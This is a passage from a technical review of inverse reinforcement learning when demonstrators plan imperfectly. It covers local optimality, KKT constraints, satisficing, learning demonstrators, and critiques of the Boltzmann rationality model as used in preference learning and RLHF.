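A demonstrator who looks far enough ahead can still miss the best plan by never considering it. The canteen might be one step away, behind a door the person never thinks to open. The demonstrator may therefore have rejected an unchosen option or never examined it, and a learner that confuses the two will infer false preferences.

### A radio with two stations

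A listener turns a radio dial marked from 0 to 10. There is a station at 2 and another at 8, with static between them. The reward at position $x$ is

$$R(x)=a\,e^{-2(x-2)^2}+b\,e^{-2(x-8)^2},$$

which has two narrow peaks of height $a=1$ and $b=3$. The listener starts at 1.5, turns the dial a little at a time as long as the sound improves, and stops at 2. Such a person is a local optimiser, a planner that improves a plan by small changes and stops when none of them helps.

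Suppose a learner knows where the stations are but not how much the listener values them. If it assumes that the listener chose the best position on the whole dial, it infers that $a\ge b$, meaning that the first station is worth at least as much as the second, when it is actually worth a third as much. As in the corridor, allowing for noise doesn't prevent this error. If the learner knows that $a=1$ and models each evening as a Boltzmann choice between the two stations with $\beta=1$, the listener's choice each evening is 4.2 times as likely under $b=1$ as under $b=3$.

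Varying the starting position doesn't help this learner much either. A listener who follows even the faintest improvement ends up at the first station from any start below about 4.95, and at the second from any start above that. How often the listener reaches a station therefore depends on how much of the dial leads to it, and hardly at all on how good it is. If all starts are equally common, the listener ends up at each station on about half the evenings, and the Boltzmann learner concludes that the two are worth nearly the same.

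A learner that assumes only local optimality compares position 2 with nearby positions. It infers that the first station is better than the static on either side, so $a$ is positive. The second station contributes $b\,e^{-72}$ to the reward at position 2, which is too little to affect the listener's choice, so the learner learns almost nothing about $b$.

### Inference from slope and curvature

In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) turned this idea into an algorithm for continuous problems such as driving or moving a robot arm. The algorithm is meant for demonstrators like a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route.

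They start from the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, applied to whole sequences of actions. If $u$ is the demonstrated sequence and $r(u)$ its total reward, then

$$P(u)=\frac{e^{r(u)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}.$$

The denominator covers every possible sequence $\tilde u$, including those that the demonstrator never considered. It is also the part that takes too long to compute in large problems. Levine and Koltun replace the reward inside it with a second-order approximation around the demonstrated sequence,

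$$r(\tilde u)\approx r(u)+(\tilde u-u)^{\top}g+\tfrac12(\tilde u-u)^{\top}H(\tilde u-u).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the total reward with respect to each action, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of its curvatures. The integral is now that of a bell curve, which has an exact formula. The term $e^{r(u)}$ appears above and below the line and cancels, so the height of the reward has no direct effect on the result. For $d$ action variables, the log-likelihood is

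$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,g^{\top}H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi.$$

When the gradient is near zero, no small change would improve the path much to first order. If the curvature is also negative in every direction, the path is near a peak. The first term is then close to its maximum of zero, and the second is larger for sharper peaks. Among rewards that put a peak at the demonstrated path, the method therefore favours those under which small deviations lower the reward most. If the reward curves upwards in some direction, the integral is infinite and the approximation fails. To avoid this early in the search, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that makes every demonstrated path a peak, then gradually reduce its weight to zero.

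On the radio dial, a stop at a small distance $\delta$ from the first station gives approximately

$$\mathcal L=-2a\delta^2+\tfrac12\log(4a)-\tfrac12\log 2\pi.$$

The best-fitting $a$ is $1/(4\delta^2)$, which is 25 for a stop 0.1 away and 6.25 for a stop 0.2 away. These heights are relative to the listener's noise, because the model fixes $\beta$ at 1. The formula doesn't include $b$, the height of the other station.

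Evenings that start near 8 could supply the missing comparison. A peak three times as high curves three times as sharply, so the average squared distance of the listener's stops from the peak would be a third as large at 8 as at the lower peak. But the learner can infer the relative heights this way only if it knows that both peaks have the same width, because stops also scatter less around a narrower peak.

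Levine and Koltun tested their method on a simulated navigation task with a reward peak in the centre and four pits around it. They produced locally optimal demonstrations by improving randomly chosen actions until small changes no longer helped. To score a learned reward, they found the globally best paths under it from 32 new starting points and measured how much true reward those paths lost. Their method converged to the correct policy, but the standard maximum-entropy method, which assumes global optimality, did not, however many locally optimal examples it received. Some of the standard method's error came from having to divide the plane into cells. The result shows that a learner can recover a good global reward from locally optimal demonstrations. It probably succeeded here because the demonstrations started from many different points and the learner had a grid of 25 features of known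 shape.

The method also worked on simulated robot arms of increasing complexity, and it reproduced the general style of people who drove a simulated car aggressively, evasively or close behind other cars. Nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the driving test measured only how closely the method's behaviour matched theirs.

Under the weaker assumption, a demonstration gives weaker evidence about alternatives that the demonstrator never approached. If the listener had scanned the whole dial before returning to 2, that would be good evidence that $a\ge b$, but the method would ignore it. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that methods assuming global optimality learn more from each example when that assumption is true.

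### Demonstrators who stop at a constraint

A demonstrator may also stop on a slope because something is in the way. Suppose the dial jams at 1.8, where the sound is still improving with a slope of 0.74. A learner that expects a slope of zero wherever the demonstrator stops will misread this stop.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the zero-slope rule to such cases. If a demonstrator minimises a cost $c(\xi)$ over paths $\xi$ that satisfy $q(\xi)\le 0$, then under mild conditions a local optimum has a multiplier $\lambda$ such that

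$$\nabla c(\xi)+\lambda\nabla q(\xi)=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,q(\xi)=0.$$

The multiplier measures how strongly the constraint limits the demonstrator. It is 0.74 on the jammed dial and zero wherever the constraint has no effect. The learner inserts the observed path into these equations and looks for reward weights and multipliers that satisfy them, without solving the planning problem.

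*Inverse KKT*, by Englert, Vien and Toussaint, minimises the squared size of the left-hand side of the first equation. When the cost is a weighted sum of known features, this is a quadratic programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the equations, like the degenerate all-zero reward in Ng and Russell's work, so the method requires the weights to add up to 1. For a robot sliding a box across a table, it took 49 seconds, compared with almost two hours for a method that repeatedly solved the planning problem. In a small test with a contact constraint, it performed about as well as Levine and Koltun's method. First-order conditions use less information, though, because they ignore curvature and so cannot distinguish a peak from the bottom of a valley.

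They are also very sensitive to noise. When Englert and colleagues added random errors to optimal movements of a simulated arm, the inferred cost stopped producing successful movements once the errors had a standard deviation above 0.00002. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, identify one cause of such failures. If a measurement puts the jammed dial at 1.79, the constraint appears to have no effect, so the third condition forces $\lambda$ to zero and the learner treats the listener as free to move. With continuous measurement noise, a reading of exactly 1.8 has probability zero, so the learner almost never identifies the constraint correctly.

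Rickenbach and colleagues replace each constraint with a penalty for violating it, and infer the size of the penalty together with the reward. With perfect data, this gives the same reward as before. With noisy data from three simulated systems, it did better than the usual ways of loosening the equations. Another option is to model the noise explicitly. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (2020) found this more robust than a fast method based only on the KKT conditions.

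The learner may not know the constraints on the demonstrator. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses the KKT conditions to infer both the constraint and the cost. Several constraints may explain the same path, so the method labels a place safe or unsafe only if that label holds under every constraint that fits the demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) also infers unknown constraints from the KKT conditions.

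### Options rejected and options never examined

Economists usually infer preferences from purchases by assuming that a buyer values the chosen goods at least as much as anything else they could have afforded. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function explains a finite set of purchases if and only if these comparisons never contradict one another in a cycle. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the theorem to IRL. But each comparison depends on the assumption that the buyer considered the goods they didn't buy.

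In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice", meaning they examine options until they find one that is good enough. Suppose a menu lists soup, curry and pie in that order. A diner values them at 5, 7 and 9, reads from the top and takes the first dish worth at least 6. The diner rejects the soup, orders the curry and never reads about the pie. If a learner assumes the diner read the whole menu, it correctly infers that the diner prefers curry to soup, but wrongly infers that the diner prefers curry to pie.

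A consistency test may not detect this. As long as the menu order stays the same, the diner takes the curry whenever it is available and otherwise chooses pie over soup. A careful reader who likes curry best and pie second would make the same choices. Reversing the menu exposes the difference, because the satisficing diner then orders the pie.

If the learner knows that a diner reads the menu from top to bottom and orders the first dish that is good enough, it can separate the dishes the diner rejected from those they never saw. The dishes above the chosen one were not good enough, and the diner's opinion of those below it is unknown. But if no dish is good enough, the diner reads to the end and goes back to the best one. That choice shows that the diner prefers it to everything else on the menu, so the learner also needs to know whether the diner read past the chosen dish before ordering.

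Caplin, Dean and Martin's *Search and Satisficing* (2011) recorded this kind of information in an experiment. Each option was an amount of money written as a series of additions and subtractions, so participants had to work out what it was worth. They could change their selection at any time, and the experimenters paid them according to their selection at a random moment, so they had a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected. A switch is therefore evidence that the participant had examined both options and thought the second better. Most participants searched one option at a time and stopped when they found one that was good enough. Their standard for "good enough" changed with the circumstances, so a learner can't assume that a threshold measured in one setting applies in another.

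Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay's *Revealed Attention* (2012) shows what can be inferred without a record of the search. They assume that removing an option the person hadn't noticed leaves the set of noticed options unchanged. So if removing an unchosen option changes the choice, the person must have noticed that option and rejected it. For example, a customer orders salmon from a menu of salmon, trout and pasta, but orders pasta when the trout is unavailable. The customer must have noticed the trout on the full menu, and so prefers salmon to trout. These choices don't establish whether the customer prefers salmon to pasta, because they may have overlooked the pasta on the full menu or the salmon on the menu without trout.

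This test relies on changes in what the demonstrator chooses. In the earlier example, the diner still orders curry if the restaurant removes the soup, which they rejected, or the pie, which they never saw. The test therefore can't distinguish the rejected dish from the unseen one, but a record of what the diner read can.

### People who choose among familiar routines

People also limit their search to methods they already know. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) give the example of someone who crosses a city by taxi or on foot and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even though it would be faster. A learner that sees this person take a taxi should not conclude that they like riding in taxis.

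Their model applies the Boltzmann formula to a choice between whole routines, such as "drive to work", as well as single actions. The learner observes only the actions, so it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of routines that could have produced them. Cundy and Filan tested this on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares, some of which carried no penalty for entering. The driver planned partly by heading for familiar places, which weren't always on the best route. With data from more trips, a standard Bayesian learner gave the true reward a lower and lower probability, while a learner given the driver's routines kept giving it a high one. In a further test, the learner was told only that the driver had up to three routines, each leading to one of 16 places. After five trips, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the standard learner gave it less than 0.03.

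Cundy and Filan also used data from Wikispeedia, a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. The game assigns each player a target, so experimenters know the true goal, which is unusual for human data. The learner had to choose between the target and a random article that was equally far away. It already did better than chance, and adding routines for reaching common pages such as "United States" and "Europe" raised its average accuracy modestly, from 62 to 66 percent. The method is hard to apply to richer behaviour because the number of possible sequences of routines grows exponentially.

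### Demonstrators who are still learning

Someone new to a task may choose poorly at first because they haven't yet found out what works. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe a person who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. The researchers prove what an observer can infer under two assumptions about how such a person improves.

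The first assumption is that the person's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer who always predicts the person's previous choice will then do nearly as well as the person. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the person likes each genre. For example, someone who watches a thriller every evening meets the assumption whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all genres equally.

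The second assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann model with estimates that approach the true rewards. The observer can then infer the differences in reward from how often the person chooses each genre. If $\beta=1$ and the person chooses thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent, a thriller is worth about 0.69 more than a comedy, and a comedy about 1.10 more than a documentary. Inaccurate early estimates distort these figures, but the choices they affect make up a shrinking share of the record. If the person's total error grows with the square root of time and every genre keeps some minimum share of the choices, the observer's average error tends to zero. The person's continuing mistakes make this possible because they show how bad the person thinks each alternative is.

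That method treats early behaviour as contamination that fades. A learner can also use the demonstrator's improvement as evidence about the reward. Suppose the radio listener turns the dial by an amount proportional to how steeply the sound improves along it. The slope is $1.21a$ at position 1.5 and $1.21b$ at 7.5, so the first turn is three times as large near the better station. A learner that sees a turn from each position can infer that $b=3a$ without knowing the constant of proportionality. Each turn gives no information about the station at the other end of the dial.

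*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) applies this idea to whole policies and looks for a reward that explains each change from one policy to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the demonstrator's states and actions, but assumes that the demonstrator follows the gradient in small steps of a known size. People may not improve so regularly, and a 2019 method by Jacq and colleagues makes the looser assumption that later actions are better than earlier ones.

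Changes in behaviour can reveal preferences that settled behaviour does not. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a person who presses one of two buttons and receives an apple or a banana. If both buttons give each fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. Someone who is still learning this, and who tends to press the first button again after it gives them an apple, probably likes apples.

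Giles and Chan then compared beginners with experienced demonstrators in simulated grid worlds with 25 possible rewards. The beginners estimated the value of each action from their own experience and chose actions using the Boltzmann model. Their choices revealed more about the reward than those of experienced demonstrators when choices were noisy ($\beta=2$), and less when choices were nearly optimal ($\beta=10$).

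The observer needed the right assumption about which kind of demonstrator it was watching. With the wrong assumption in either direction, the probability it gave to the true reward after 181 episodes was barely above the initial 4 percent. Errors in the details of the learning process were usually less harmful. In one set of tests, the observer misjudged how much the demonstrator relied on complete outcomes rather than its own estimates of what would follow, but still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent over most of the range.

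Experimenters often let people practise before recording them. Giles and Chan's results support this if the observer assumes a fixed policy, because that observer's inferences were worst in the earliest episodes. If the observer instead has a reasonable model of how people learn, the practice sessions may be worth recording too.

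## The Boltzmann model, which treats limited planning as random noise

The Boltzmann model treats every departure from the best plan as noise, and the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. Learners rarely have information about whether a demonstrator stopped planning too early, overlooked an option or was still learning, and the model doesn't require it.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who walks to work each day by one of three routes. Suppose route B is worth 3 to this commuter, route A is worth 2 and route C is worth 1. With $\beta=1$, the Boltzmann model predicts B on 67 percent of days, A on 24 percent and C on 9 percent.

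### Arguments for the formula

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. The commuter takes B 2.7 times as often as A, and closing route C should not change that. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses a slightly stronger condition, under which the odds depend only on the difference in value. If $\psi(d)$ is the odds for a difference of $d$, the odds of B against C must equal the odds of B against A times the odds of A against C, so

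$$\psi(d_1+d_2)=\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2).$$

If better options are always more probable, only $\psi(d)=e^{\beta d}$ satisfies this equation, which gives the Boltzmann formula. The argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference would work, so the argument does not single out the Boltzmann formula when people only compare pairs.

The Boltzmann formula can also be justified by the observer's ignorance. Suppose we know only that the commuter's choices are worth 2.58 on average. Many sets of probabilities have that average, and under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out one. The Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$ gives those probabilities. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula this way for a person who satisfices. The larger the shortfall the person tolerates, the smaller $\beta$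 is.

The argument closest to limited planning treats thinking as costly. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a person who weighs the expected value of a choice against the cost of processing information. If $p^0_a$ is the probability of option $a$ before any thought, the person chooses the probabilities $p_a$ that maximise

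$$\sum_a p_a\,Q(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{p^0_a},$$

and the solution is $p_a\propto p^0_a\,e^{\beta Q(a)}$. When thinking is free, $\beta$ is infinite and the person always picks the best option. If all options are equally likely beforehand, $p^0$ drops out and leaves the usual formula.

Learners normally make that last assumption, but it removes the part of the formula that could represent a habit. If the commuter's default is A with probability 0.8 and each other route with probability 0.1, then with $\beta=1$ the commuter takes A on 72 percent of days and B on only 25 percent. A learner would have to know the default to infer rewards from such behaviour.

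Pitis considers it significant that several independent arguments lead to the Boltzmann formula, but they give limited support to it as a description of people. Pitis's axioms are about how an agent should choose. The maximum-entropy argument is about what to assume when we know only how much reward the demonstrator loses to errors on average, and we know more than that if we know the demonstrator plans two steps ahead.

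Luce's condition also fails when some options are nearly the same. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among 11 equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91 percent. The reward a learner infers therefore depends on how it counts the options. Suppose a person goes to a canteen and a kiosk equally often, and the learner lists ten slightly different paths to the canteen but only one to the kiosk. With $\beta=1$, it will infer that the kiosk's reward is 2.3 higher than the canteen's. Economists reduce this problem by grouping similar options and modelling the choice of group separately.

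### A commuter who repeats the same mistake

Now suppose the commuter takes route A every day. Route B is better, but it first leads away from the office, and the commuter never plans far enough ahead to discover where it goes.

In the Boltzmann model, the odds of a mistake depend only on how much value it loses, not on how hard the better plan is to find. Suppose the same commuter also chooses between two park paths at lunchtime, whose values also differ by 1. Both paths are in plain view, and the commuter always takes the better one. The model still gives a mistake here the same odds as a mistake on the commute. If a learner knows the values, ignores route C and fits $\beta$ to equal numbers of route and path choices, it finds that the commuter is right half the time. The best-fitting $\beta$ is therefore 0, which means random choice, even though the commuter's choices are completely predictable.

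The information-cost argument doesn't remove this problem, because it measures cost by how far the final probabilities are from the default. Settling on one of two options that are equally likely by default has an information cost of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whether the comparison takes a glance or an hour of planning.

The model also predicts that serious mistakes are extremely rare. If route A were worse by 10 instead of 1, the predicted odds of taking it over B would fall to 1 in 22,000, but the short-sighted commuter would still take it every morning.

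Errors by artificial agents also seem to depend on more than the value lost. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examined 14 fast AI systems in cases where a system had every fact right but still chose the wrong action. Of 53,382 such errors, 56 percent occurred in states where at least seven systems made one, compared with 16 percent when the errors were randomly shuffled. The Boltzmann model can explain some clustering, because it predicts more errors where the options are close in value. But it never assigns a worse action a higher probability than the best one. In states where the 13 other systems all failed, each system was right only 1 to 16 percent of the time, which would fit the model only if there were many options of nearly equal value.

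The Boltzmann model also assumes that a person's errors are independent of one another. As Laidlaw and Dragan show, once the reward and the current state are known, the model's prediction doesn't depend on what the person did before. If the person takes route A on each of the first four days, the model still gives route B a probability of 67 percent on the fifth.

A learner inferring the reward treats each of those days as independent evidence. Suppose it compares the true values with a false hypothesis that swaps A and B. Each walk along A favours the false hypothesis by 2.7 to 1, so four walks favour it by 55 to 1 and ten by 22,000 to 1. If the commuter chose a route on the first day and then followed it out of habit, all these walks reflect one decision, and the odds should stay at 2.7 to 1.

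The model also assumes that the person knows what every option is worth, because the values in its formula are exact and include everything that follows from an action. The commuter in this model knows that B is better and sometimes takes A anyway. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a person who fit the model perfectly would have to estimate these values perfectly, and they conclude that the model does not capture bounded rationality.

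Many IRL methods use a "soft" version of the model, which assumes even more. It replaces the value of the best future action with

$$V(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

which adds a bonus for having several options. With $\beta=1$ and no discounting, a road leading to two restaurants worth 4 each is worth 4.69. If a person takes this road and a road to a single restaurant equally often, the learner infers that the single restaurant is worth 4.69, even if the person values all three the same.

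### What fitting beta can and cannot correct

The simplest response to these problems is to estimate $\beta$ instead of assuming a value. Choices alone reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so the learner needs some choices for which it already knows the reward, or at least its scale.

A lower $\beta$ makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from each walk. With $\beta=0.1$, four walks along route A favour the false hypothesis by only 1.5 to 1, but after 100 walks the odds are again 22,000 to 1. In a repeated choice between two options, any positive $\beta$ leads the learner to conclude that the more frequent choice is better, so if the demonstrator consistently makes the same mistake, fitting $\beta$ can delay the wrong conclusion but can't reverse it.

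In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the learner assumes a wrong value $\hat\beta$ for $\beta$. They prove that if a person's choice loses $L$ compared with the best one, the learner's model gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\hat\beta L}$ under the true reward. For one walk along route A, where $L=1$, this limit is 0.37 if $\hat\beta=1$ and 0.007 if $\hat\beta=5$. A learner that overestimates $\beta$ therefore treats mistakes as strong evidence against the true reward.

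Underestimating $\beta$ is usually safer than overestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues support this with a proposition that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every $\hat\beta$. The proposition is too strong. If someone always picks an option worth 3 over one worth 2.9, a reward that puts the two further apart makes those choices more probable than the true reward does, at any positive finite $\hat\beta$. With two options, the learner still gets their order right, which is often enough for good decisions.

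Ghosal and colleagues ran experiments on grids of 100 squares in four colours, where the reward depended on the colours a person stepped on. The learner first fitted $\beta$ to five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. They scored the inferred reward by normalised regret, which is 0 if acting on it earns as much as acting on the true reward, and 1 if it earns no more than acting at random.

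When the simulated people were Boltzmann choosers, the learner with a fitted $\beta$ did about as well as one given the correct value. A learner that always assumed $\beta=1$ did much worse when the people were noisier than $\beta=1$ implies. When they were less noisy, its regret hardly rose, but its squared error in the reward parameters did.

In the more relevant tests, the simulated people had a bias as well as Boltzmann noise with $\beta=1$. Myopic people used a low discount factor. People with an "extremal" bias cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it. Ghosal and colleagues compared a default learner that assumed $\beta=1$, a learner that fitted $\beta$, and an oracle that knew the exact bias.

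Fitting $\beta$ reduced regret for the myopic and extremal biases, but not for optimism. The oracle often did much better than the fitted learner. With myopia and the extremal bias combined, each at a strength of 0.5, regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) for the default learner, 0.11 (0.08) for the fitted learner and 0.05 (0.10) for the oracle. Fitting $\beta$ removed most of the excess regret here, and the experiment was too small to show whether the oracle was better than the fitted learner.

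Myopia of this kind probably suits the method because it looks like noise. A low discount factor shrinks the differences between distant outcomes, so at a fixed $\beta$ a myopic person chooses more randomly, as a person with a lower $\beta$ would. The fitted $\beta$ varied little across rewards for myopic people but much more for optimists, which supports this explanation. Some strongly optimistic or pessimistic behaviour did not resemble Boltzmann choice under any reward.

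Even a good fit did not guarantee a correct reward. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model matched the myopic behaviour almost perfectly, but the fitted learner still did worse than the oracle. Nearly all the candidate rewards matched the behaviour equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one.

Varying the default confirmed that overestimating $\beta$ is dangerous. For myopic demonstrations, a default of $\beta=0.5$ came closer to the fitted learner than $\beta=1$, and a default of 5 was worse. These results concern people who discount steeply and choose noisily. Ghosal and colleagues did not simulate people with a sharp planning cut-off and little noise, like the commuter on route A, who make the same error every time.

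They also tested seven real people, aged 21 to 58. To know the true reward, they told participants what each colour was worth. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons of paths for each of five rewards. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the player did nothing. For each reward, the learner fitted $\beta$ to the data from the other four.

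Fitting $\beta$ improved on the default for demonstrations ($p=0.02$) but made no clear difference for comparisons ($p=0.34$), which participants had answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request ($p=0.0001$). The results come from 35 trials but only seven people. Many errors probably came from time pressure and slips of the fingers, which resemble random noise more than a failure to plan does, so the study provides little evidence about people with limited foresight.

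Choosing the feedback helps because, in the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative kind from people who made few errors, while comparisons were more informative from noisy people. A learner needs a separate $\beta$ for each kind of feedback to know which to request. The advice to guess a low $\beta$ has an exception here, because a learner that underestimates how reliable comparisons are may request too few of them.

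The method assumes that people can adopt a reward that someone else gives them, and that they make the same kinds of errors pursuing it as they do pursuing their own goals.

### Probabilities for whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to whole policies instead of single actions or paths. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, the probability of a policy $\pi$ is

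$$P(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)},$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total discounted reward. The person in effect draws one policy and sticks to it. After four walks along route A, most of the probability is on policies that favour A, so the model predicts A on the fifth day even though it knows that B is better.

Laidlaw and Dragan combine the formula with a starting distribution over policies, which they set before considering any reward. They chose one that favours people who nearly always do the same thing in the same state. A starting distribution that favoured less consistent people predicted real players less well.

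There are far too many policies to list, so they trained a neural network to turn a string of random numbers into a policy. They rewarded the network for producing policies that earned a high reward and differed from one another. They then sampled 50,000 policies, recorded how each one played, and trained a second network on these records to predict a player's next action from the previous ones. They used no human data to train either network.

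The main test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The researchers gave the models the game's reward and tested them on recordings of pairs of people playing for about three minutes in each of three kitchens. Neither the ordinary Boltzmann model nor a program trained to play optimally predicted the players' actions better than chance. The policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people.

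Part of this difference came from players standing still, which accounted for most of their recorded actions. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the Boltzmann model did better but still trailed the policy distribution. The same check showed that the reward mattered, because a version that ignored it did poorly on the remaining actions. That version had seemed to predict well before mostly because it predicted that players would stand still.

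They also trained artificial partners to play with people simulated by each model, then paired these partners with a program that imitated human players. In all three kitchens, partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving the partner a memory of the other player's earlier actions made little difference, possibly because such partners are hard to train.

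None of these tests inferred a reward. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't be relied on to infer an unknown reward. They expect their better predictions to lead to better reward learning, but they left this to future work.

Suppose that each of the commuter's possible policies always takes the same route, and that $\beta$ is set so that the three routes keep their probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first walk along A favours the false hypothesis by 2.7 to 1, and later walks add no evidence, because they repeat a policy the commuter has already chosen. The learner no longer becomes certain of the false hypothesis, but it doesn't find the true one either, because its only evidence is misleading.

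The policy distribution also keeps the assumption that a mistake's probability depends on how much reward it loses. It therefore still assigns an extremely low probability to a person missing a very valuable option because the option is hard to find. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that both models may work poorly for people who are far from optimal.

### A different beta for each comparison

The Boltzmann model is also part of a common method for training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Researchers usually assume that raters choose between two answers as the Boltzmann model predicts, with each answer's reward as its value.

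Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as halving the difference in quality. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this lowers a rater's accuracy on a pair from 90 percent to 75 percent. The paper's method, which uses comparisons to correct a faulty reward function, tolerated a 10 percent increase in this noise but did worse when the noise doubled.

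In direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, $\beta$ equals the strength of a training penalty divided by the noise in the raters' judgements (*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, 2026). An engineer who tunes $\beta$ to make training work well has therefore not measured how reliable the raters are.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own $\beta$. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In their method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a rater's choice reflects a bias of this kind. The comparison then gets

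$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}},$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. In their larger experiment, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30. A comparison with $D=0.3$ therefore gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with $D=0.5$ gets 0.05. This is close to a filter that discards the comparisons the judge distrusts.

That experiment used a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers generated the labels themselves, without human raters, usually with three labels for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. They then compared their method with training at a fixed $\beta$ of 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions. The same language model scored 42.4 percent before this training.

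| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed $\beta$ | $\beta$ set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

Other fixed values of $\beta$, and values chosen at random, did no better with three biased labels per correct one, as the Boltzmann formula predicts. If three-quarters of the labels for a question favour the wrong answer, the best-fitting reward for that answer is higher by $(\log 3)/\beta$ for any positive $\beta$. With the judge's help, the one correct label might get a $\beta$ of 0.95 and the three biased ones 0.05 each, so when training begins, the correct label has a weight of 0.95 and the biased ones have a total weight of 0.15.

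The correction therefore depends on the judge's ability to identify biased answers. Compared with fixed-$\beta$ training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55 percent of the time. Before training, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those.

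A smaller experiment on 205 questions, with 21 kept for testing, shows why the judge has to look at the chosen answer. When Horter and colleagues based $\beta$ only on how likely a question was to provoke bias, the trained model was right 9.4 percent of the time, about the same as with a fixed $\beta$. When they based it on the answer the rater chose, accuracy was 54.6 percent. A $\beta$ that depends only on the question weakens correct and biased labels equally, so the model still learns the majority label.

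This matters for raters who put in limited effort. Horter and colleagues say their method could partly address problems such as raters' limited time, attention and care, but their experiments don't vary any of these. The biases in the smaller dataset are errors of judgement, such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy, not limits on planning. Horter and colleagues also cite a 2024 method by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that comes closer to measuring effort, because it adjusts $\beta$ using signs of difficulty such as the time a rater spends. That should help when hard questions make raters answer more randomly. But if hard questions lead most raters to the same wrong answer, a lower $\beta$ for those questions will still leave that answer ahead.

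## How much error a wrong model of the demonstrator causes

The corridor, the radio dial and the commuter are small examples in which assuming the wrong planner leads to a badly wrong inferred reward. They don't show whether assuming a nearly correct planner would give a nearly correct one. Researchers have studied this question with simulations and proofs, and some of the proofs seem to contradict each other.

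### Simulated people with known biases

Chan and colleagues modelled biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Lowering the discount factor makes the modelled person value future rewards less, and running the calculation for only $h$ rounds limits planning to $h$ steps. Other changes produce Boltzmann noise, hyperbolic discounting, loss aversion, optimism, an illusion of control over chance events, or a concern only for the most intense moment of an experience. Each change has a parameter that sets its strength, so a learner can assume the right bias, the right bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong bias.

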